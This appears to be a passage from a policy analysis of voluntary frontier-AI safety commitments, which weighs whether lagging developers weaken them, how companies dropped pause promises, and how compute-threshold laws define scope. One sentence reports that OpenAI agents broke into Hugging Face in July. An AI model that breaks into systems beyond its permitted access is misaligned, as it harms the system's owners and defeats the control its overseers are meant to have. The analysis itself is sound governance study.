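A careful company could still get a low score. Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so a company could score badly despite good private practices, or well despite ignoring its own promises. They also checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work, so a company could earn points for a threshold so high that its models would do great harm before reaching it. They applied the same criteria to every company regardless of its models' capabilities, and some lagging developers may have scored low because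 they reasonably chose not to plan in detail for dangers they were far from creating.

The ranking also depends on what is measured. SaferAI's researchers put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework describes specific ways a catastrophe might happen. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covered safety work more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent. The scores are also becoming dated, since they refer to Naver's first framework and to an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

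For assessing the charge of theatre, the study is most useful as a measure of how much a company has publicly committed to. Cohere's 8 percent means that its framework barely addresses most of what SaferAI's researchers wanted to see, so it contains little that Cohere could be shown to have broken.

### What companies did after signing at the White House

The 2023 White House commitments allow a more direct test of what companies did. They are also a fairer test of lagging developers than the Seoul commitments in one respect, because the September version imposed real duties even on companies far behind the frontier.

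Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company got a point only if, by the end of 2024, it had published evidence that it was doing what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreeing about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

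The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69.0 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 44.6 percent. Apple, which signed alone a year later, scored 13.3 percent. Signing early probably does not explain the higher scores, because Inflection, the only lagging developer in the first cohort, scored 37 percent, below the second cohort's average. Without Inflection, the first cohort's average rises to 74 percent.

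Ten of these companies also signed the Seoul commitments. Seven of the 30 indicators matter most for severe risks. Three cover red-teaming, three cover the security of model weights, and one covers whether the company publishes safety evaluations.

| Company | Overall score | Points on the seven indicators |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 6 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 6 |
| Google | 77% | 4 |
| Microsoft | 73% | 3 |
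| Amazon | 67% | 3 |
| Meta | 67% | 3 |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 2 |
| IBM (lagging) | 53% | 0 |
| Cohere (lagging) | 43% | 1 |
| Inflection (lagging) | 37% | 0 |

The three lagging developers average 44 percent overall, compared with 71 percent for the seven frontier developers. On the seven indicators, the lagging developers earned one of 21 possible points, for Cohere's use of outside red-teamers, while the frontier developers earned 27 of 49. IBM earned most of its points on other indicators, such as describing its models' capabilities and supporting education in AI.

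This is the most damaging evidence so far against the lagging signatories, but several features of the study exaggerate the gap or make it less clear. The study counts only what companies made public, and just one of the eight commitments asked for public reporting. IBM may have tested its own models by attacking them for months without writing about it. The method also favors large companies with staff to produce reports and web pages. Members of the Frontier Model Forum got most of the points for sharing information on risks largely because they were members, and none of the three lagging developers belonged.

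The companies also have very different businesses. The second cohort includes Adobe, Salesforce, Palantir and Scale AI, none of which is mainly a developer of general-purpose models. Wang and colleagues point out that a clause on protecting model weights makes little sense for a company that largely doesn't develop models. Companies could score points on other clauses that didn't apply to them. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, but only eight of the sixteen made models that produce either. The other eight met the indicators only because they had nothing to label.

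These problems push the scores in opposite directions. Suppose a company that makes no audio or image models scores 13 points out of 30, or 43 percent. Removing the labelling indicators, which gave it four points, lowers its score to 9 out of 26, or 35 percent. If it also develops no models of its own and scored nothing on the three indicators for protecting weights, removing those raises its score to 9 out of 23, or 39 percent. The corrections could move an individual company several places in the ranking, but they are too small to explain a gap of 24 percentage points between the cohorts.

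They matter less for Cohere and Inflection, which developed their own models and so could apply clauses on red-teaming and securing weights. By the end of 2024, more than a year after signing, neither had published evidence of an insider threat programme or of limits on who could access the weights. Meta and NVIDIA hadn't either, and both scored zero on weight security.

Some companies also claimed more than they had shown. Salesforce, which did not sign at Seoul, cited its rewards for people who report security flaws but did not state that these covered its AI systems. Meta counted its public descriptions of its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, but Wang and colleagues disagreed. Signatories that judge their own compliance are likely to judge it generously.

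The study includes only companies that signed. It can show that lagging signatories did less than leading ones, which is roughly what one would expect given their budgets, but not whether they did more than they would have done without signing.

### A comparison from the chemical industry

Researchers could make that comparison for Responsible Care, a voluntary programme in the chemical industry. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The American manufacturers' trade association adopted Responsible Care a few years later. Members promised to follow codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, but the programme set no explicit penalties for those that didn't.

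*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety program, with companies that had not joined. It used the reports of toxic releases that American law requires from many plants, and allowed for differences in size and type of production. Members did not outperform non-members and, if anything, improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join for the reputation without doing the work.

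Like the chemical industry's promises, the Seoul commitments reassured the public about a frightening technology and carried no penalty for breaking them. The Seoul commitments may be even easier to neglect, because a chemical company releases pollution every day and has to report it, while a lagging AI developer can go for years without anyone finding out whether it would keep its promise to withhold a dangerous model.

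Comparing signatories with non-signatories doesn't settle the matter, because if outsiders copy a programme's good practices, members will look no better than non-members even though the programme has worked. Supporters of wide membership expect such copying, so for them the comparison is too strict a test. So far there has been little copying in AI. China's industry commitments left out the thresholds, and no company that did not sign the Seoul commitments appears on METR's list.

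There is no AI equivalent of the chemical industry's emissions data. The closest data covers only four companies, and there too the signatories, Z.ai and Mistral, did no better than the non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### Failures that people can see because companies signed

Supporters of wide membership can fairly say that the lagging signatories look bad because they signed. Alibaba and DeepSeek have published no framework either, but Stelling and colleagues mention them, in the same footnote as Z.ai and Mistral, only as companies that made no promise. A missing framework at DeepSeek matters about as much as one at Z.ai to anyone worried about what a model can do, yet only Z.ai appears on lists of companies that broke their promises, because DeepSeek never made one.

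Counting frameworks is fairer, and the lagging signatories do better on this measure. Four of the twelve published a framework, while METR's list includes none from a company that didn't sign. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because Magic seems to have written its framework before it signed. Companies that already planned to write one may also have been more willing to sign. METR built its list around the Seoul promise, so it could have missed a framework from a company that didn't sign. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these numbers that signing made companies less likely to publish.

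A signature also gives outsiders something to hold a company to, though the value of seeing a failure depends on whether anyone acts on it. The Midas Project could grade companies in February 2025 because each had accepted the same task and deadline. One of its managers, Jimmy Pham, said that governments and civil society had to stop companies from "profiting from the reputational benefits" of promises they didn't keep.

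There is little sign that public lists have led lagging developers to act. The older copy of METR's list names seven signatories without a framework, not counting IBM and Samsung. By December 2025, NVIDIA had published a framework and xAI had replaced its draft with a final version, but the other six companies were still on the list. Both companies that acted are in the frontier group and may have been preparing for regulation anyway. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached.

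Mistral's case shows that a company can lose little by ignoring the lists. The Midas Project publicly named it in February 2025 for falling short of its commitments. Sixteen months later, Mistral still had no framework and remained Europe's leading AI company.

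## Whether a wider membership weakens the commitments

When Mistral fails to publish a safety framework, OpenAI's promises stay the same on paper, but critics of wide membership think they still weaken. Wide membership could dilute commitments in two ways. Governments might soften a text so that more companies will sign it. Or the text might stay as strict, but a signature might come to mean less because companies that do very little have also signed.

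One could detect any softening of the commitments by comparing the wording of successive ones, and any loss of meaning by looking at how regulators, customers and other companies treat the signatories.

### The trade-off between breadth and depth

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom in 1996 defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, a treaty that everyone obeys may achieve nothing, because the governments may have promised only what they already intended to do. In 1998 they argued that if every member has to accept the same terms, the least willing member sets them, so a treaty open to everyone from the start tends to be shallow. They thought a few keen governments would get a deeper agreement by starting alone and admitting others as those became willing to accept the terms.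 The European Union grew roughly like this, from six founding members.

Whether the same happens with AI companies depends on which of them are least willing to accept strict commitments. Suppose ten companies negotiate a single text, and the strictest version each would accept is different, with one company at each level from 1 to 10. If the three frontier companies are the most willing, they could agree on a text with a strictness of 8, and letting in the other seven would cut it to 1. If they are the least willing, their own text would already have a strictness of 1, and the others could join without weakening it.

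Whether a wider membership weakens the commitments probably depends on what they require. A promise to stop if a model becomes too dangerous places little burden on a company that is unlikely to build such a model. Lagging developers therefore have little reason to demand a weaker version, unless they release open-weight models. They have more reason to resist duties that apply immediately, whatever their models can do. An outside audit that costs $2 million a year is a trivial expense for Google but a painful one for a start-up. A wide membership would therefore probably weaken the immediate duties but not the conditional ones.

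The Seoul text fits this expectation. Twenty companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but they promised only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders help assess their models. The White House's September 2023 revision partly fits. Officials told the eight newcomers to test for dangers only "where relevant", but they also made the commitments cover more of each company's models. Neither case proves that lagging developers caused the soft wording, since large companies also dislike outside inspection.

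### What companies promised in New Delhi

At the fourth summit in the series, held in India in February 2026, the Indian government announced new voluntary promises called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta as signatories, alongside four Indian developers, Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Cohere, a lagging developer that had signed the Seoul commitments, also joined.

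Under the first of the two commitments, companies analyse how people use their AI systems and publish the results in anonymised, aggregated form. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* quotes the Indian IT ministry's stated aim, which is to "generate evidence that supports policymaking" on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change. Under the second, companies work on testing whether their systems perform well in different languages and cultural settings. According to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*, companies can choose their own evaluation tools and methods.

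Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls these "a pair of safety commitments", but they are safety commitments only in a loose sense. Neither deals with biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, or includes a threshold or a promise to stop. Neither follows up on the safety frameworks that eight Seoul signatories still owed.

Neither the number of members nor their distance from the frontier can explain why the Seoul commitments cover severe risks and the New Delhi commitments don't. In New Delhi, a government brought in several small developers and the text no longer covered severe risks, which could be read as evidence that wider membership weakens commitments. But Seoul had a longer list of companies, twenty in all from North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf, and its commitments included thresholds.

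The host's agenda explains the missing thresholds better than the wide membership does. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes how the summits moved from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley Park in 2023, through Seoul and Paris, to its practical effects in New Delhi. India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. Indians speak dozens of major languages, so the government had an obvious interest in how well American models handle them. Another of India's aims, according to the title of IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, was to include the Global South. The Indian government probably chose both the subject of the commitments and the Indian signatories to make AI more useful to countries like India. If so, India's agenda led to both the wide membership and the missing thresholds, and neither caused the other.

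It also isn't clear why the Indian developers would have objected to thresholds, which would have barely constrained them at their level of capability. An early draft containing thresholds that one of them had asked to remove would be good evidence for the membership explanation, but no such draft seems to have been published.

The first commitment requires little change from at least some signatories, even in the area it covers. Anthropic had been publishing anonymised data on how people use Claude since February 2025, a year before the summit. The second may require more change from the American companies, because many standard tests are in English.

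The Seoul commitments still apply to the companies that signed them, since the New Delhi summit did not replace them. If the summit did any harm, it was by giving ministers and companies something new to announce when they could have asked why so many of the old promises were unfulfilled. A host with other priorities could have let that chance pass no matter which companies signed.

### A narrow club at the White House

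The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is close to a test of a narrower membership. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of six American companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because the White House adopted the phrase as its official term that day. If lagging developers weaken commitments, the Accord, which includes none, should be noticeably stricter than the Seoul text.

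The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the one-page Accord, including all four of its "layers of controls and audits". First, a company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and adds that models should not hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

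| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Twenty companies on three continents | Large American companies, Cohere and four Indian developers | Six American companies |
| Severe risks | Each company sets thresholds | Not covered | Companies monitor for several named dangers |
| If a company cannot control the risk | It will not develop or deploy the model | No equivalent | It fixes the problem, with no promise to stop |
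| Outside checks | Companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part | No equivalent | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| Publication | A safety framework by a fixed date | Anonymised data on use | Nothing in the four layers |

The Accord is stricter than the Seoul text on outside checks and the role of the board, but weaker on thresholds, stopping and publication. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if small companies resist immediate duties and leading companies resist conditional ones. It is limited evidence for that explanation, because different governments arranged the two texts more than two years apart.

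The Accord's wording is also soft. Its signatories "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies at the US Treasury, says a government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way. The word "will" appears only where the companies agree to meet regularly and set standards. Martin is slightly harsh, since the companies also state towards the end that they "are committed to doing this". But he is right that the Accord is less detailed than the White House commitments of 2023, even though those covered a wider group, which by that September numbered fifteen companies, including Cohere and IBM.

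### Whether the Accord changed anything

By the treaty scholars' definition, the Accord is deep only if the six companies will now do things they would not otherwise have done. AI Central's opinion piece *Incumbent Advantage* argues that the companies already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight, so they promised nothing new. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that the Accord goes little further than the companies' existing commitments, and that the regular meetings may turn out to be its most important part.

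AI Central's claim is too sweeping. In July the Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so xAI would have to change quite a lot to satisfy the second layer. Nvidia had also done less than the leading developers. The Accord may therefore require more change from its weaker members than from Anthropic or OpenAI, though the weaker members are also the most likely to ignore it.

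American law was already moving toward external audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, compares the external audit to laws that California enacted in October to validate AI auditors, and notes that Illinois already requires safety audits. A company that expects the law to require an auditor gives up little by promising to hire one.

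The Accord also sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise the companies and creates no certification system, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out, and it doesn't specify what the auditors must test. In Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, Luiza Jarovsky, who works on AI governance, observes that the text never defines "alignment" or "robust internal controls", and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the industry, notes that it contains nothing about slowing down. Tom Wheeler argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the main fault is that companies can decide how much oversight they get.

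Some signatories had wanted more than the Accord contains. Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development until safeguards caught up. He wanted the government to regulate every American frontier company and to require outside audits and permanent, embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed and promised to accept embedded evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Of these measures, the Accord includes only outside audits, which are voluntary.

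A single reluctant member can hold back even a small group, and several participants here could have done so. According to reports cited by Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’*, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta proposed the Accord at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. The host, the Trump administration, had repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation in favour of what Trump called "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). As in New Delhi, the convening government seems to have influenced the content more than the number of companies did.

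The Accord's narrow membership also had a drawback. The Accord refers to the responsibilities of "every company", but it has no member outside the United States, so it leaves out every Chinese developer. Microsoft and Amazon sent representatives to the meeting but did not sign. No other company appears to have joined since. Crowell & Moring still counted six signatories on 26 October, and Baker Botts reported no new ones on 30 October.

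Under the treaty scholars' plan, a small group agrees on demanding terms and later members have to meet them. The Accord's founders kept the group small but didn't set demanding terms, so a company that joined next year would have to do little to meet them. The terms could still burden that company if they became law, which the Accord suggests may make sense "over time". AI Central argues that medium-sized and open-weight developers would then have to build from scratch the kind of organisation the six already have. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has similarly warned against companies using safety to protect themselves from competition. These concerns are a reasonable argument for including some smaller developers when companies draw up standards, though those developers might push for weaker ones.

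### Whether weak members spoil a shared reputation

In the second kind of dilution, the text stays the same but outsiders stop trusting its signatories. Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski, political scientists who study voluntary environmental programmes, treat such a programme as a club whose members share a reputation. More members make the club better known, which benefits all of them. But if outsiders can't tell which members meet the programme's requirements, a member that does nothing benefits from the shared reputation while damaging it for the rest. Prakash and Potoski's main remedy is to check on members through outside audits, published results and penalties.

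In 2003, Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared which companies joined the environmental programmes of four American trade associations. They found that a programme without real sanctions can attract the worse performers, because those companies have the most to gain from a better image. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had this problem. Lenox and Nash found some evidence that an association can avoid it by being willing to expel members, as the forest industry's association was.

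The Seoul commitments have none of these protections, and their wider membership made signing a less reliable sign that a company had published a safety framework. By December 2025, all eight signatories at the frontier or with the means to reach it had published one, compared with 12 of the 20 signatories overall.

But few regulators or business customers judge an AI company only by whether it signed the commitments at Seoul. Most can tell OpenAI from Naver, whereas a chemical company's neighbours may never have heard of it before an accident. It is hard to think of a customer who trusted Anthropic less because Inflection also signed. A shared reputation also matters less because METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute report on companies by name.

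The loss might still matter if it gave leading companies less reason to sign or to keep their word. In the earlier illustration, a signature was worth $5 million in publicity and access, and the leader lost $20 million by signing honestly. If weak members reduced the signature's value to $3 million, the leader would lose $22 million. A company prepared to lose $20 million for safety probably wouldn't change its mind over another $2 million.

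Lagging developers benefit from the leaders' good reputations, but they can also be hurt by the leaders' bad publicity. In May 2024, The National ran a headline about developers from the Emirates joining Google and Microsoft in a safety pledge, which associated a research institute little known outside the field with two famous companies. The worst publicity of 2026 came from frontier companies, most of all from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. It may well have made cautious business customers more suspicious of AI companies generally, including Cohere.

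Critics argue more convincingly that broken promises set a bad example. Several lagging signatories missed the February 2025 deadline, and no government publicly penalised them. Executives at larger companies could see that breaking a promise made to two governments had very few consequences. Those executives did weaken their own promises, and the example plausibly made it easier for them to do so.

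### How frontier companies retreated from promises to pause

The most serious weakening of safety commitments so far has come from companies at the frontier. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote in its revised framework that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

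Anthropic went further with version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, and it relied more on published plans for improving safety and on regular risk reports. The company cited its rivals' behaviour as a reason for the change.

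This is strong evidence against the idea that lagging developers do the most to weaken the commitments. All three companies referred to competitors, and they must mostly have meant close ones. OpenAI's clause concerns "another frontier AI developer", so neither Naver's weak framework nor Mistral's missing one could have triggered it. Leading companies also had more reason to fear the promise to stop than any other part of the Seoul text, because they were the ones who might soon have to keep it.

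Anthropic's finances give some idea of what a pause could cost. Martin, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leaked prospectus showed an operating loss of $8 billion on revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025, and that it had committed much of its cash to infrastructure. A company in that position needs new models to sell. Martin argues that companies will move money from capability to safety only when a safety failure hurts them more than falling behind does, and nothing in the Accord changes that calculation.

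One can reply that the companies were looking for an excuse. A company that would rather not stop anyway will find it convenient to believe that its competitors won't stop, and outsiders will find that claim almost impossible to test. But Amodei's proposals in September suggest that at least some of the concern was sincere, because he asked for rules that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else. The same facts also fit Ferguson's suspicion that the large companies want rules that only they can afford.

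Competition does not always lead developers to release a model, either. Nautilus reports that, in the week of the Accord, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, though no agreement with rivals required this. The decision came after months of damaging incidents, while regulators were investigating. OpenAI may have made the kind of calculation Martin has in mind and judged that a release would harm the company more than a delay.

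### Whether including rivals would reduce the pressure

If companies abandon their promises because they fear their rivals, getting those rivals to make the same promises might help. That would be an advantage of wide membership and a reason to accept somewhat weaker wording.

Mutual promises have not worked so far. When Anthropic dropped its commitment, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all promised at Seoul to stop, but Anthropic evidently did not trust those promises enough to rely on them. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, explains that restraint makes sense for each side only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. She thinks the two countries could manage this without trusting each other, through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

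Some simple numbers show why a signature alone may achieve so little. Suppose a company gains 10 if it pauses and its rivals do too, loses 30 if it pauses alone, and gains or loses nothing if it carries on. If q is the chance that the rivals also pause, pausing is worthwhile when

10q > 30(1 − q), that is, when q > 0.75.

If a joint promise raises q from 0.2 to 0.4, the company's confidence doubles but its decision doesn't change, because pausing still has an expected loss of 14. If inspections raise q to 0.9, pausing has an expected gain of 6. The example leaves out the temptation to carry on while everyone else pauses, which would mean the company needed an even higher q before it chose to pause.

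Each additional rival also makes it less likely that all of them will pause. If each of three rivals has an independent 90 percent chance of pausing, the chance that all three do is 73 percent, just below the level needed. Leaving one of them off the list would not help, since it could still overtake the company that paused. A government that wants leading companies to keep a promise to pause therefore needs to include every rival that could take advantage of the pause, and to check on all of them.

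Which lagging developers belong in that group depends on the length of the pause. CAISI put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about six months behind the frontier overall. If a leading company paused for three months, it would end the pause still ahead of Z.ai. If it paused for a year, Z.ai could pass it, though this might take longer than six months, because companies that follow the leaders learn from them and would probably slow down too. A company two years behind is too far back to matter in any pause that anyone has seriously proposed.

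By this standard, the Seoul list includes the wrong lagging developers. Cohere, Naver, Samsung and IBM put little or no pressure on Anthropic to keep going. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are close enough to matter in a long pause, but none of them signed. Z.ai signed but has not provided a framework, so its rivals cannot know when it would stop. The Accord includes none of these four Chinese companies, so it cannot reassure an American executive worried about China.

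Competition law also complicates any agreement between rivals to pause, because it generally forbids companies from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei asked the US government to waive these restrictions for work on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature on a text that promises regular meetings could be read as a sign that federal officials would not object. Even then, others could sue, and Crowell & Moring reports that private plaintiffs have already done so over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

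## Terms on which lagging developers could be included

The Seoul commitments gave every company the same text, so a lagging developer had to either accept all of it or stay out. Governments could instead offer terms suited to a company whose models are not yet dangerous but may become so. How much these terms would add depends on which companies the law already covers.

### Where the laws draw the line

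Legislators in Europe and the United States started from training computing power when deciding which developers must manage severe risks. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train it. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough.

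California's line is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and its law adds a revenue test. Under the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every developer above that line must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents within 15 days, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, must also publish and follow a safety framework.

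Illinois copied both lines in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The main addition, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, is a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These laws also cover foreign companies. They apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

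| Law | Who it covers | Main duty | Lagging signatories it probably catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and limit severe risks | Mistral, perhaps Z.ai, and Inflection if it still offers its 2023 model in Europe |
| California SB 53, lower tier | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Publish basic facts and report incidents | None |
| California SB 53, upper tier | The same, with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework | None |
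| Illinois SB 315, upper tier | The same as California's upper tier | A framework and a yearly audit | None |

The last column is a judgement, since most of these companies do not publish their computing totals. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations, according to Crowell & Moring, and a lagging signatory is unlikely to have trained one. IBM, Samsung and Naver easily pass the revenue test, but their models appear to fall far below the computing threshold. Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025, which would have put it in California's lower tier however large its models were.

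The European entries are based on estimates. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data, and then by six. For GLM-4, which Zhipu released in June 2024, Epoch AI used 200 billion parameters and ten trillion tokens and got 1.2 × 10²⁵, just over the 10²⁵ threshold. The parameter count is a guess, and a model a fifth smaller would have been under the threshold. Epoch AI is more confident about Inflection-2, which it lists among the models known to exceed 10²⁵. Outside estimates put Mistral Large 2, also from 2024, at about twice the threshold.

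A newer and much better model can use less computing. Z.ai says its February 2026 model, GLM-5, uses about 40 billion of its parameters at a time and was trained on about 28.5 trillion tokens. The same rule gives 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third below the European threshold. Post-training would have to add nearly half as much computing again for the model to cross it. If Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on a similar scale, the European presumption may not cover it, even though it is the lagging signatory's model that most deserves attention. The Commission would then have to designate the model for it to be covered.

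Mistral, Cohere and IBM have signed the European code of practice. But the European Commission explains that the code's safety chapter applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. If Cohere and IBM are not among those companies, their signatures commit them to very little on severe risks, much as their signatures at Seoul did.

The code also has easier terms for some companies above the line. Small and mid-sized businesses can comply in simpler ways, including by reporting less. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company of any size can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that the company need not publish a summary of its framework for a similarly safe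 model. Mistral could therefore have given regulators a framework that it has not made public.

### What a promise can add below the lines

In the law's opening findings, California's legislators said they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but acknowledged that these companies' models might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law.

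The gap could close by itself because training runs keep growing. Crowell & Moring cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of these would surely come from companies that now lag. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to handle many more models or raise their thresholds.

California may well raise its threshold. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions so that they apply to developers "who are themselves at the frontier". If legislators keep raising the threshold to track the leading developers, the law will have the same flaw as the Seoul scope clause.

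A voluntary promise to publish a framework may be the only commitment on severe risks that Cohere or Naver has, whereas for Anthropic or Google it now mostly repeats a legal duty. Lagging developers' signatures may therefore matter most in future commitments, contrary to critics who say they matter least, provided that the commitments ask for something these companies would not do anyway. For example, a commitment could ask every developer to report serious incidents involving its weaker models, which California's law encourages frontier developers to do but does not require.

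### A lighter tier with a trigger

Under a lighter tier, a lagging developer would run a short set of tests for dangerous abilities before each major release, publish the results, and name a senior person responsible for them. It would not need a full safety framework yet. California already has something like a lighter tier, but smaller developers there only have to describe their models, not test them.

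The officer needs the power to delay a release. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five leading companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. It reports that Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who decides with the chief executive whether certain safeguards are sufficient, while OpenAI relies on an advisory group. The standards hold top management ultimately responsible and stress that it must provide enough resources, a point most of the frameworks leave vague. At a small company the officer might also run the team that wants to launch, so the terms should let the officer report directly to the board.

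The hardest part is choosing what moves a company into the full tier. Under Magic's framework, Magic makes that judgement itself. A better trigger would be based on a reference model. If a lagging developer's new model did as well on agreed cyber tests as GPT-5.3-Codex, for which OpenAI had already added safeguards, the developer would have to publish a full framework before releasing it. This would apply the European idea of a "similarly safe" model in reverse. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a company relying on a comparable model also examine how the differences between the two models could affect the risk. This would help identify models that do badly on general tests but have one dangerous skill.

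Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, suggests earlier triggers. He wants standards bodies to draw up a shared list of "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model needs before it has a dangerous capability. Companies would use this list in place of their own loosely worded thresholds. If, for example, a serious cyberattack took five such skills, a developer might enter the full tier when its model had three, while it still had some time to prepare.

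The drawback is that ISO, the international standards organisation, reviews its standards every five years, while a hacking benchmark can become outdated in two. Pistillo suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could agree on a preliminary list first. That would be quicker, but no lagging signatory belonged to the Forum when the Seoul frameworks came due, so the leaders would be writing the test for when smaller rivals face heavier duties.

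Checking the lower tier need not cost much. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* proposes several methods, the simplest of which is a survey that outside researchers fill in. Another is an audit, in which the auditor sees confidential documents and talks to key staff. Governments could use surveys for the lower tier and reserve audits for companies that have passed the trigger.

A company's models could still go from harmless to dangerous in a single release. Z.ai's score on ExploitBench more than doubled in two months, which is less time than most companies would need to write a framework and hire people to carry it out. The terms should therefore require a company to publish its framework before it releases the model, because a company given six months to comply could release the weights first. A company could also stay in the lower tier by testing its models badly.

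### Thresholds that do not move with the frontier

Governments could instead keep a single tier and rewrite the scope clause to cover any model with a specified ability, regardless of what other companies have released. Every signatory would test its models for that ability and decide in advance what to do if a model has it. A company two years behind would need the same safeguards that the leader needed two years earlier.

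Companies disagree about what to compare a model with. In a report on its members' frameworks, the Frontier Model Forum describes two baselines. A static baseline fixes the acceptable level of risk at a certain date, while a marginal one measures how much the new model adds to existing risk. The Forum thinks a static baseline is clearer but could handicap a careful developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A marginal baseline adapts to circumstances but can let total risk rise gradually, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

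A marginal baseline, which compares a model's risk with the risk that already exists, would excuse most lagging developers, because their models rarely do anything new. But small increases in risk can compound. Suppose each company may release a model that raises the chance of a catastrophe by up to 5 percent of its current level. Ten releases that each used the full allowance would raise the chance by 63 percent (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every company followed the rule. A fixed ceiling of 20 percent above the starting level would stop the fourth release.

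The marginal view makes sense when anyone can already download a model with the same dangerous ability, because keeping a second one private protects few people. It makes much less sense when the only comparable models are closed. Fair terms would let a company point to an existing model only if that model is just as easy to misuse.

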